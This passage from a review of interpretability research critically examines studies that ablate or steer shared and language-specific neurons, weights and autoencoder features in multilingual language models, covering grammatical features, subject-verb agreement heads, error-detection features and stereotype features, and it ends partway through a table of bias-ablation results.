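In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. They gave a model the same question in ten languages and recorded each neuron's output at the last token, where the model begins its answer. A neuron counts as active if its output is above zero. It is "all-shared" if active in all ten languages, "partial-shared" if active in two to nine, "specific" if active in one, and "non-activated" if active in none.

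Each label applies to a neuron on one question. Almost no neuron kept the same label across a whole test set, so the all-shared group changes from question to question. An all-shared neuron in this study needn't have high prevalence over many inputs.

Wang and colleagues then set each group to zero in BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model trained to follow instructions, and tested it on two tasks. In XNLI, the model reads a statement and decides whether a second one is true, false or inconclusive. In the knowledge-editing task, the model reads an English passage containing a made-up fact and answers a question about it, usually in another language. The table averages the accuracy scores over the nine languages they report.

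| Neurons set to zero | Share of neurons (XNLI) | Accuracy (XNLI) | Share of neurons (editing) | Accuracy (editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 9.3% | 8.69% | 4.4% |
| Partial-shared | 10.30% | 46.2% | 13.20% | 43.9% |
| Specific | 3.12% | 46.4% | 4.87% | 44.8% |
| Non-activated | 76.73% | 31.4% | 73.20% | 16.3% |
| Random | 5% | 46.4% | 5% | 33.9% |
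| Random | 25% | 46.1% | 25% | 33.2% |
| Random | 75% | 32.3% | 75% | 6.4% |

The number of neurons doesn't explain why removing the all-shared group was so damaging. The partial-shared group was slightly larger, and removing it lowered XNLI accuracy by half a point. Removing a random quarter of the neurons lowered it by little more. The random controls for knowledge editing are harder to interpret. Removing a random 5% of neurons lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but removing 25% lowered it by less than one further point. Those runs may differ from the baseline in something other than the number of neurons removed, so XNLI gives the cleaner comparison.

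The test of specific neurons was weaker than the table suggests. The group pools neurons for all ten languages, but only the German-specific ones are active on a German question. If each language has an equal share, those make up about 0.3% of all neurons, compared with nearly 10% for the all-shared group. The non-activated neurons also contributed to the model's performance. Removing them all at once, over three quarters of the model's neurons, lowered XNLI accuracy by 15 points, so many must have had outputs below zero.

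Activation strength is a more serious problem for the comparison. Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron contributes to its block's output, and the all-shared neurons had the highest average, especially in the upper layers. They also calculated how far each neuron's output pushes the model towards the correct answer. On English knowledge-editing questions, this score averaged 0.07 for all-shared neurons, nearly 600 times the average of 0.00012 for partial-shared ones. Removing the all-shared group therefore removed much more of the signal, even though the groups were similar in size.

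Some of this difference probably follows from the definition of sharing. If a neuron's output varies randomly from one language to another with a standard deviation of 1, a neuron with an average output of 3 will be above zero in all ten languages about 99% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a neuron with an average output of 0.1. Sorting neurons by how many languages activate them therefore partly sorts them by strength. Separating the effect of sharing from that of strength would require comparing all-shared neurons with partial-shared neurons that are equally strong on the question being asked.

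The damage also looks like a general collapse. Guessing at random among the three XNLI answers would give an accuracy of about 33%, but without its all-shared neurons, BLOOMZ scored 16.7% in English, 3.5% in German and 1.4% in Turkish. A model that had lost only its ability to compare two statements should still do about as well as guessing, so these scores suggest that the model mostly stopped giving any of the three permitted answers. The Turkish result is especially clear because the intact model scored only 34.9%, so a loss of skill at the task could explain almost none of the drop.

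Llama-2-7B-chat gave a similar result on XNLI. Setting its all-shared neurons to zero lowered average accuracy from 48.0% to 5.2%, while removing the partial-shared neurons raised it slightly, to 48.9%. The all-shared group was larger in this model, at 22% of neurons. But removing a random 25% of neurons lowered accuracy only to 40.8%, so the group's size can't explain most of the drop here either.

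### A core chosen for its importance

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, removed individual weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They studied six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French separately, and gave every weight $\theta$ an importance score for each language $L$:

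$$I_L(\theta) = |\theta| \cdot \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta^{(t)}}\right|$$

A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss $\mathcal{L}_L$ was sensitive to it over the training steps $t$. Cui and colleagues added each weight's three scores and called the top 1% the shared core. To find French-specific weights, they took each weight's percentile rank in French, subtracted the higher of its ranks in English and Chinese, and kept the 1% with the largest difference. They found the English-specific and Chinese-specific weights the same way, then set each group to zero.

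Removing the core from Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Giving every token the same probability would produce a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, roughly 150,000 for Qwen2.5, so the damaged model predicted text much worse than uniform guessing. Its final-layer vectors also largely stopped clustering by language, and a score for how clearly they do so fell from 0.43 to 0.06. Removing language-specific weights left the clusters separate and did more limited damage.

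Cui and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the models with the brain. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language (English, Chinese or French), and predicted the scans from each model's final-layer vectors. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 60% on average. Removing language-specific weights had a smaller effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, this effect was largest for speakers of the matching language.

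The groups in this study are equal in size, but the selection rules make them differ greatly in importance. The core consists of the weights with the highest total importance, so it would be surprising if removing them did little damage. The language-specific rule instead ranks weights by how much their importance percentile differs between languages. A weight at the 99.9th percentile in French and the 99th in the other two languages has a difference of only 0.9 points. A weight at the 60th percentile in French and the 5th in the others has a difference of 55 points, so it ranks higher even though it is much less important for French.

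The core weights needn't be shared, either, because a weight with importance scores of 30, 0 and 0 in the three languages has a higher total than one with scores of 9, 9 and 9. The experiment shows that a small set of important weights is indispensable, but not that they are important because they are shared across languages. A better comparison would use weights that are equally important for French but differ in their importance for English and Chinese.

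Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general collapse could account for part of the loss in brain prediction. They also removed random weights as a control, and they note that the losses were concentrated in brain areas that process language. They think these results make a purely general explanation less plausible but don't rule it out. The random weights match the core in number but presumably not in importance, so I think this control provides only limited evidence. For further tests, Cui and colleagues suggest varying the percentage of weights removed and comparing lesions that harm overall language modelling equally.

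### Neurons shared by some languages

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, gave each neuron a single label for a whole dataset. They studied MistralMathOctopus-7B, a model trained for mathematics in several languages, on word problems in ten languages. For each neuron, they measured the probability $p_k$ that it is active while the model processes answers in language $k$, and calculated

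$$\text{score} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

where $p'_k$ are the same probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The sum is an entropy, which is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. The other term lowers the score of neurons that are very active in at least one language. Zhang and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores, then counted the languages in which each neuron's activation probability was among the top 5% of all such probabilities. They call a neuron "language-specific" if the count is one and "language-related" if it is two to nine. "General" neurons have high activation probabilities in all ten languages.

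Languages other than English had an average of 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related neurons each. Switching off both groups for a language lowered accuracy in that language more than switching off the specific neurons alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that related neurons also contribute significantly to performance. Switching off both groups removes about 2,600 neurons, over four times as many as switching off the specific group, so the experiment doesn't show whether a related neuron matters more or less than a specific one.

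This result seems to conflict with *Sharing Matters*, where removing partial-shared neurons had almost no effect. The selection rules may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues included every neuron that was above zero in some of the languages at one token, while Zhang and colleagues kept only those that were active unusually often. The difference in tasks may also matter, because a mathematical solution runs over many tokens and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

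Switching off all the related neurons of one language mainly affected that language and had little effect on the others, even though every related neuron is shared with at least one other language. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the sharing is spread fairly evenly. For example, if each related neuron were shared by three languages, removing 2,006 of them from German would remove about 450 from each of the other nine languages on average, and most of those languages would keep over three quarters of their own related neurons.

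English was an exception, with only 46 specific and 603 related neurons, and switching them off had a negligible effect on English accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that English shares most of its neurons with nearly all the other languages, so their method counts those neurons as general.

### Narrow features with large local effects

If wide sharing were necessary for a large effect, removing a feature that is active in only one language should do little. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For every layer and language, they ranked features by their average activation in that language minus their average activation in the nine others:

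$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the average activation of feature $s$ in language $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average over the other languages. One hundred sentences per language were enough to find features with high activation in one language and near-zero activation in the rest.

Deng and colleagues removed the top two features for each language by directional ablation, one layer at a time. The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in other languages, and the size of the rise varied considerably between layers. Directional ablation also acts where a feature is inactive, so the effect on other languages could have been large.

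These features seem to represent the language of the surrounding text as well as that of individual words. When a Spanish phrase came before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun and the noun's own language feature became less active. This may be why removing so few features has such a large effect, since a model needs to know the language of a text to predict almost every token in it.

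Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, using English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. For each language, they took the features that fired in all 100 sample sentences and filtered out those that also fire on random tokens, which typically left fewer than five. Removing the top two at a given layer substantially raised the loss on that language and had negligible effects on the others. The increases were generally larger in later layers.

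English was again an exception, since removing its features barely changed the loss in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information about English with general concepts and spreads it over many features. A simpler explanation is that the top English feature was barely active, with an average activation near zero, whereas the top features for the other languages were strongly active. Both explanations could be true, because spreading information over many features could leave each one weak.

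The large effects in other languages could also be partly due to how strongly the features activate, since both studies chose the most active of their language-specific features. Neither study removed features that are active in every language as a comparison. The studies show that a narrow feature can have a large effect where it fires, but not that narrow features have larger effects than shared features that activate equally strongly.

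A feature at the top of one language's ranking may be shared with another language. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 10 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 in the eight other languages. Its score $\nu$ is 9 for French and about 7.9 for Spanish, so it could rank near the top for both. Deng and colleagues found that in layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. They use this overlap to explain why removing French features substantially raised the loss on Spanish in some layers. The loss on Japanese barely changed in any layer. The shared features seem to matter in both languages, though the effect on French was larger.

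### From a group to one of its members

Even if removing a group of shared units does great damage, each unit may have little effect on its own. The damage from removing a group equals the sum of the damage from removing each member only if the members don't interact. The random controls in *Sharing Matters* allow a rough check of whether the damage adds up this way. Removing the whole all-shared group from BLOOMZ lowered XNLI accuracy by 37 points, so if the damage added up, removing a quarter of the group should lower it by about 9 points. A random quarter of all neurons should contain about a quarter of the all-shared group, but removing one lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, even though this also removed about a quarter of every other group.

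Most all-shared neurons in BLOOMZ therefore seem dispensable as long as enough of the others remain. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the damage was closer to additive. If it were fully additive, removing a quarter of the all-shared group would lower accuracy by nearly 11 points, but removing a random quarter of all neurons lowered it by about 7. However, accuracy is a coarse measure and may miss smaller effects.

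Deng and colleagues found that, in some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the separate increases. For Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum in every layer. One possible explanation is that each French feature can partly compensate when the other is removed, which would be a form of self-repair. If removing either feature alone raised the loss by 0.1 nats and removing both raised it by 1 nat, researchers who tested only single features would conclude that neither mattered much. The same could be true of shared features, so a small effect from removing one of them doesn't show that the group is unimportant.

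Neurons within a group also differ in their effects. Wang and colleagues scored how far all-shared neurons pushed towards the correct answer on English knowledge-editing questions. The scores ranged from −0.94 to 1.85, with an average of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.6 (variance 0.36), so many of these neurons must have pushed against the correct answer. We therefore can't tell from the group's large effect whether a given neuron in it would help, do harm or make no difference.

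Neurons also don't correspond one to one with features. Setting an all-shared neuron to zero may remove small parts of several features, including some specific to one language, while leaving most of each feature in place. The damage from removing such neurons therefore can't be attributed to any particular shared feature.

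## Ablating and steering shared grammatical features

Grammar is convenient for studying shared features because linguists have already labelled number, gender and tense in many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues present the strongest evidence that more widely shared features have larger effects. They found features that influence the representation of the same grammatical property in many languages, and removing a small, widely shared set of them caused most of the damage.

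### How much the languages share

Brinkmann and colleagues compared two models of similar size. Llama-3-8B was trained on text that was over 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was built to support 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from a collection that labels the grammatical properties of every word.

They trained a separate probe for each language and each property, such as feminine gender or past tense, leaving out properties labelled in fewer than six languages. Each probe's input is the sum of a sentence's residual-stream vectors at layer 16, the middle of the model. They trained their autoencoders on the same layer and used attribution patching to estimate each feature's influence on each probe. A few features had most of the influence, so they kept the top 32 for each probe.

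The overlap between languages, measured as intersection over union, reached 50% for some properties, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. The dictionary has roughly 33,000 features, so two random lists would almost never share even one. Overlap was higher for properties that more languages mark, such as number, and was similar in the two models with a few exceptions. Training mostly on English doesn't seem to have stopped Llama from learning shared features.

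Feature 22860 was among the most influential features in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The number of languages in which a feature is influential roughly follows a power law, so a small set of features is influential in nearly all the languages, while most features are influential in only a few.

Some multilingual features aren't specific to one property. On average, two properties had 13.9% of their multilingual features in common, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages mark gender and number on the same word, as in the French pronoun "il". A feature that influences the masculine probe in ten languages may therefore partly represent singular number.

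### Removing the shared features

Brinkmann and colleagues then measured the probes' accuracy again after ablating each of three sets of features: those on only one language's list, those on at least two lists (the multilingual features), and the most multilingual quarter of the second set. In Llama 3, ablating all the multilingual features reduced average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%. They conclude that the most widely shared features explain most of the probes' behaviour.

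It is difficult to attribute this result to sharing because of how the features were selected. The experiment included only features that strongly influence at least one probe, so it never tested features that are active in all 23 languages but have little influence. The researchers then ranked the multilingual features by how many languages they were influential in and by the average strength of their effect. The top quarter therefore contains features whose influence is both wide and strong, much as the "shared core" of Cui and colleagues consisted of the weights with the highest total importance.

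The comparison with single-language features has a similar problem. If, for example, 24 of the 32 features on the Polish list also appear on another language's list, removing all multilingual features takes away 24 of the features that matter most to the Polish probe, while removing all single-language features takes away 8. As with the core weights, a fairer test would match the two groups in number and in the strength of their effects.

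The small difference between 64% and 61% is also hard to interpret. If guessing gives 50%, the probes are only 14 points above chance once the top quarter is removed. Removing the other three quarters first might have lowered accuracy a lot.

A more basic limitation is that the probe reads layer 16 and the ablation edits layer 16, so the model's later layers play no part in the result. If $w$ is the probe's vector of weights, removing feature $i$ from every token of a sentence changes the probe's logit by exactly

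$$\Delta = -(w \cdot v_i)\sum_t f_i(x_t)$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction and $f_i(x_t)$ is its activation on token $t$. The effect is the feature's total activation multiplied by how closely its direction lines up with the probe's weights. If the activations add up to 10 and $w \cdot v_i$ is 0.3, the logit falls by 3. A probe that was 88% confident that the sentence contained a plural noun (a logit of 2) would then give it a probability of 27% (a logit of −1).

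When two features align equally well with the probe, the more active one always has the larger effect, so activity and effect go together partly by construction. The formula doesn't account for whether any later layer uses the feature.

The project page for *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes the ablation as reducing the model's own ability to predict properties such as subject-verb agreement. The paper's experiment supports only the weaker claim that ablation reduces what a linear classifier can recover from layer 16.

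### From the probe to the translation

The paper's translation experiment comes closer to testing behaviour. Brinkmann and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B two example translations and a new sentence to translate between English, French, German and Turkish. While the model generated the translation, they fixed one multilingual feature at a multiple of the highest activation recorded for it in ordinary text. They tested features for tense, number and gender, except gender in Turkish, which doesn't mark it.

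To score the intervention, they generated one translation with it and one without it, ran both through the unmodified model, and checked whether the probe for that property labelled them differently. Because the probe is now applied to text that the model wrote, a changed label is evidence of a change in behaviour, although probe errors can still affect the score.

Changing one feature was often enough to flip the label, for example from feminine to masculine, but for some properties it often wasn't. Each success rate comes from 64 examples. The researchers hand-picked the features with the most interpretable activations, tried several strengths and kept the one that worked best, so a typical shared feature would probably flip the label less often.

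The interventions were also fairly selective, since the labels from probes for other grammatical properties rarely changed. But these probes can't detect changes in meaning or wording. In one example from the first version of the paper, Brinkmann and colleagues strengthened a past-tense feature during a translation from Turkish. The verb changed from "is showing" to "showed", as intended, but smoke rising from a plant's chimney became a cloud of smoke from a reactor. In another example, a feminine feature changed "he" to "she" in German and gave feminine titles to the two government ministers in the sentence, so it seems to have acted on every person mentioned.

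Some interventions failed, and others produced degenerate text. The researchers had to tune the strength separately for different properties and languages. If a shared feature needs twice the strength in German as in French to produce the same change, its effect at any fixed strength is not stable across the two languages. In the first version of the paper, the researchers also report that the results of changing several features at once were very sensitive to which features they combined and at what values.

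Some features that strongly affected a probe in one experiment had no similar effect on the generated text in the other. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that representing a concept differs from using it to produce text, and cite earlier work that distinguishes what a model "knows" from what it "says".

Confounding is a more mechanical explanation. If two features always fire together on plural nouns and later layers use only one of them, a probe may still give them equal weight. Ablating either feature then does the same damage to the probe, but only one of the ablations affects the verb. The two experiments also intervene on different tokens, since ablation removes a feature from the whole sentence, while steering raises it only at the last token of each generation step.

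The observation is anecdotal, so it doesn't show how large the gap is or how many features it affects. Comparing each feature's effect on the probe with its effect on the probability of the right verb would measure the gap. Until someone does this, ranking features by their effect on a probe is weak evidence about which shared features matter most to the model's output.

### Agreement in 29 languages

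Researchers can test a model's choice of verb without a probe. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, used activation patching to find the attention heads that affect subject-verb agreement. They studied 29 languages in six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). The verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages, in the cases they tested. It doesn't change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only in the third-person singular.

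Each prompt asks for the present tense of a verb and ends just before the part that depends on the subject. The Spanish verb "meter", for example, becomes "meto" after "yo" (I) and "metes" after "tú" (you). If a model splits these words into "met" plus an ending, the two prompts differ only in the pronoun and the model has to supply "o" or "es". Gidi and colleagues ran the "yo" prompt, replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the "tú" prompt, and measured how far the model moved towards "es":

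$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corr}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the logit of "es" minus the logit of "o", averaged over examples. $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ comes from the "tú" prompt, $\Delta_{\text{corr}}$ from the "yo" prompt, and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ from the "yo" prompt with the head replaced. If $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is 4, $\Delta_{\text{corr}}$ is −4 and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ is −2, replacing the head recovers a quarter of the difference between the two prompts.

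Repeating this for every head gives a map of their effects in one language. Gidi and colleagues correlated the absolute values of these maps between languages within the same model. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the correlation averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which two subjects they compared. The standard deviation across individual comparisons was 0.32. The heads that matter for agreement in one of these languages therefore tend to matter in the others, though the correlation varies a lot between pairs.

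This is evidence of shared effects, but the correlation measures how similar the pattern of effects is, not their overall size. If every head had exactly half as much effect in Finnish as in Spanish, the correlation would still be 1. Taking absolute values also discards direction, so a head that promotes the right ending in Spanish and suppresses it in Finnish counts as a match. The study doesn't measure prevalence, so it can't show whether components active in more languages have larger effects.

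To include languages without agreement, Gidi and colleagues used a second score, which measures only the rise in the correct token's logit. By this measure, two languages with agreement were still much more similar to each other than a language with agreement was to one without. Languages without agreement weren't especially similar to one another.

English allows a comparison within one language because its verbs change between "I speak" and "she speaks" but not between "I speak" and "you speak". In all six models, the English map was more like those of languages with agreement when the comparison involved the third-person singular. The shift was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models reuse the same heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. On this view, a component's importance can differ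 between two English sentences as well as between two languages.

Measurement noise could explain part of this pattern. When the verb doesn't change, the correct token is the same in both prompts, and swapping the pronoun may barely affect its logit. If so, the patching scores are small, random variation makes up more of the map, and the map correlates less with any other. The low similarity among languages without agreement and the shift in English both fit this explanation. Comparing two maps of the same language, each made from a different half of the prompts, would show how much of the difference is noise.

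For heads in the top 20 of both languages, Gidi and colleagues also measured the shares of attention going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The average similarity between languages was about 0.93, but similarity on this measure tends to be high because the profile has only three numbers and "everything else" is usually by far the largest. Heads in languages with agreement gave 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without it. Gidi and colleagues call this a stark contrast, yet the cosine similarity between the two average profiles is about 0.98.

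The prompts resemble grammar exercises, and the analysis includes only cases that the model got right, so the same heads may matter less in ordinary sentences. The study also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which could process subject information differently in each language after the heads have moved it.

### Searching for a general error detector

A feature can also be shared across grammatical rules within one language. A feature that detected grammatical errors in general would be active for many kinds of error, and removing it should make the model treat all of them as more acceptable. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for such features in GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models. They used pairs of minimally different English sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 grammatical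 phenomena.

They scored each autoencoder feature by how much more active it was on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, and took the highest-scoring features as candidates (the top 15 in GPT-2). They set all the candidates in a layer to zero and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of other features, chosen at random from those whose average activation also differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The baseline run also went through the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error can't explain the difference.

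A set of candidates passed if removing it met three criteria in the same layer. The removal had to make ungrammatical sentences more likely, and by more than the random ablation did. It had to leave grammatical sentences almost unchanged, with an average shift in log-likelihood below 0.05 and no significant difference from the random ablation. It also had to favour ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones. The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena had at least one layer that met all three criteria.

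| Model | Raises ungrammatical sentences | Leaves grammatical ones stable | Favours ungrammatical ones | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Only one of the joint passes, in GPT-2, was also statistically significant. Hardy and Padó found no feature consistently shared across all 13 phenomena and conclude that the evidence gives little support for a unified error detector.

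Removing the candidates did have real effects, but these were usually not specific to errors. For sentences with a displaced question word, such as "what" in "I know what she bought", removing GPT-2's candidates at the best layer made the ungrammatical versions about 1.8 times as likely and the grammatical versions about 1.2 times as likely. Removing random sets of features changed the average log-likelihood by less than 0.08 for every phenomenon. The random sets had as many features as the candidate sets, but those features may have been less active, which could explain part of the difference.

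The third criterion is a poor test of selectivity. Hardy and Padó require ungrammatical sentences to have a higher average log-likelihood than grammatical ones, with both measured after ablation. In GPT-2, removing the candidate features for agreement between determiners and nouns ("this dog", "these dogs") raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of grammatical ones by only 0.05. The set still failed because the grammatical sentences remained more likely on average.

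The results are more favourable if we compare the changes in log-likelihood instead. In GPT-2, ablation shifted the balance towards ungrammatical sentences for 12 of the 13 phenomena, though one of these shifts was only 0.006. Hardy and Padó had also chosen the layer for each phenomenon to pass as many criteria as possible, which probably makes the candidates look better than they are. The features seem somewhat selective, but in this analysis none of the 13 sets left grammatical sentences stable enough to pass the second criterion.

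Hardy and Padó suggest that their activation score may have missed the right features, that the autoencoders may have merged error detection with other features, or that the model may spread error detection over several layers. They also tried removing only the highest-scoring feature. That usually disturbed grammatical sentences too, so the lack of specificity wasn't simply due to removing many features at once.

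## Ablating stereotype features one at a time

Brinkmann and colleagues removed shared grammatical features in groups and scored the result with probes. Tumurchuluun and colleagues instead removed stereotype features one at a time and measured how the model's own preferences changed in three languages. This let them directly compare features whose effects are similar across languages with features whose effects differ. The features with similar effects had larger effects in only one of the four sets of autoencoders.

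They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To find the features, they used *MBBQ*, a set of questions that Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) translated from English into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish and checked by hand. The questions cover age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. The stereotypes are common among speakers of all four languages, so differences between languages should come from the model rather than the culture.

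In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. Without further evidence, the right answer is that one can't tell. Llama chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch, and gave the right answer only in Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was the one struggling, Llama still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

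### Where the information is readable and where it affects the answer

Before looking at single features, Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared two measurements at every layer. They took the questions with the extra evidence, appended either the correct answer or the stereotyped one, and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. The probes did best in the middle of the network. In Llama, their average score peaked at 0.845 in layer 15 of 32, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. In Qwen and Gemma, it peaked at about 0.9 in layers 21 to 23.

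They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer's residual stream influences the model's choice of answer. The estimated influence peaked at the final layer in all three models. The two peaks were 53% of the network's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

This method almost inevitably produces a peak at the final layer, because the model computes its answer directly from that layer's vector at the last token. Replacing that vector with its value from another prompt reproduces the other prompt's answer completely. At an earlier layer, replacing only the last token's vector usually transfers just part of the difference between the two answers, because attention still brings in information from the other tokens. Replacing the vectors at all tokens transfers the whole difference at every layer, so any variation between layers then comes from errors in the gradient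 estimate. The size of the gap therefore depends mostly on where the probes peak.

The two measurements also use different text. The probe is applied to text that already contains an answer, while attribution patching compares prompts that the model has yet to answer. The result is still a reason not to choose features by how easily a probe can read them, but it doesn't show that the model leaves stereotype information unused through half of its layers.

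### Choosing the features

Tumurchuluun and colleagues used four suites of autoencoders, each with one autoencoder per layer. One of the two Llama suites comes from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), and the other, trained on text in 21 languages, comes from *Multilingual Steering by Design* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026).

| Suite | Model | Training text | Dictionary size | Features active at once | Share of dictionary |
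|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | English | 32,768 | 50 | 0.15% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | English | 16,384 | about 158 | 1% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | Multilingual | 32,768 | about 10,827 | 33% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | Multilingual | 32,768 | about 26,893 | 82% |

For each question without the extra evidence, they compared a feature's activation on the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") with its activation on the other person ("grandson"). They kept the three features with the clearest difference for each category and layer, which excluded features that respond equally to both people, such as one that marks family members in general. They did the same for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The ablation results cover between 499 and 744 residual-stream features per suite.

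The study selects features without counting how many languages each is active in, so it doesn't measure prevalence. It can show whether features with stable effects have large effects, but not whether widely active features do.

Many of the Llama-Scope features seem to represent the right topics. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has descriptions for 139 of them, and 123 of those descriptions match the category for which Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected the feature. The disability features, for example, include groups for autism, schizophrenia, depression and chronic illness. But the 139 features with descriptions are only 8% of the 1,741 kept from this suite.

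They could compare all four suites on another measure, which finds the word whose output direction lies closest to the feature's direction. They set a threshold for closeness that only 1% of random directions exceed. The share of features exceeding it was 46.9% in Llama-Scope, 41.7% in Gemma-Scope, 8.8% in Llama-Multi and 0.8% in Qwen-Multi, so the Qwen features lie no closer to particular words than random directions do. A feature can affect the output through later layers without pointing towards any word, but the same selection procedure clearly found different kinds of directions in different suites.

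### The Language Specificity Score

To measure the effects, Tumurchuluun and colleagues turned to a different dataset. Mitchell, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *SHADES*, collected stereotypes from 20 regions and translated them into 16 languages, including English, Spanish and Dutch but not Turkish. The bias score compares how probable the model finds a stereotype about one group with how probable it finds the same statement about another. The effect of ablating feature $f$ is the change in this score:

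$$\Delta\text{bias}(f) = \text{bias}_{\text{interv}}(f) - \text{bias}_{\text{baseline}}$$

A negative value means that removing the feature reduced the measured bias. The Language Specificity Score (LSS) then compares the variation between languages with the size of the effect:

$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta\text{bias}_{\text{langs}})}{|\Delta\text{bias}_{\text{langs}}| + \epsilon}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation across languages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Features scoring below 0.5 count as language-agnostic, and the rest as language-dependent. The Category Specificity Score (CSS) applies the same formula and threshold across social categories.

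The denominator is ambiguous. The printed formula could mean the absolute value of the average effect, but the accompanying text describes the denominator as the mean absolute effect. These values differ when a feature raises bias in one language and lowers it in another. The invented examples below give both versions.

| Feature | English | Spanish | Dutch | Standard deviation | LSS, absolute value of the average | LSS, mean absolute effect |
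|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uneven | −0.30 | 0.00 | +0.06 | 0.157 | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| Tiny but even | −0.0010 | −0.0012 | −0.0008 | 0.00016 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Under both versions, the even feature is language-agnostic and the uneven one is language-dependent. But the uneven feature has the larger average absolute effect, 0.12 against 0.10, and its effect in English is three times that of the even feature. The tiny feature gets the same score as the even one although its effects are a hundred times smaller, which is the case Tumurchuluun and colleagues warn about.

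With three languages, a feature gets the same label whichever denominator is used. The two versions of the CSS can differ only if the effects have different signs, and then both are above 0.7. With more contexts, the choice of denominator can change the label. For example, if ablating a feature changes bias by −0.10 in five categories and by +0.01 in a sixth, the CSS is 0.502 when the denominator is the absolute value of the average effect and 0.482 when it is the mean absolute effect.

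### What the ablations did

Between 6% and 18% of the features were language-agnostic, depending on the suite. None was category-agnostic.

| Suite | Features ablated | Language-agnostic | Average change in bias | Ablations that reduced bias | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 535 | 98 (18%) | −0.0553 | 62.5% | −1.005 |
| Gemma-Scope | 744 | 42 (6%) | −0.0156 | 58.1% | −1.312 |
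| Qwen-Multi | 702 | 44 (6%) | −0.0008 | 50.6% | −0.123 |
| Llama-Multi | 499 | 36 (7%) | +0.0002 | 43.4% | −0.052 |

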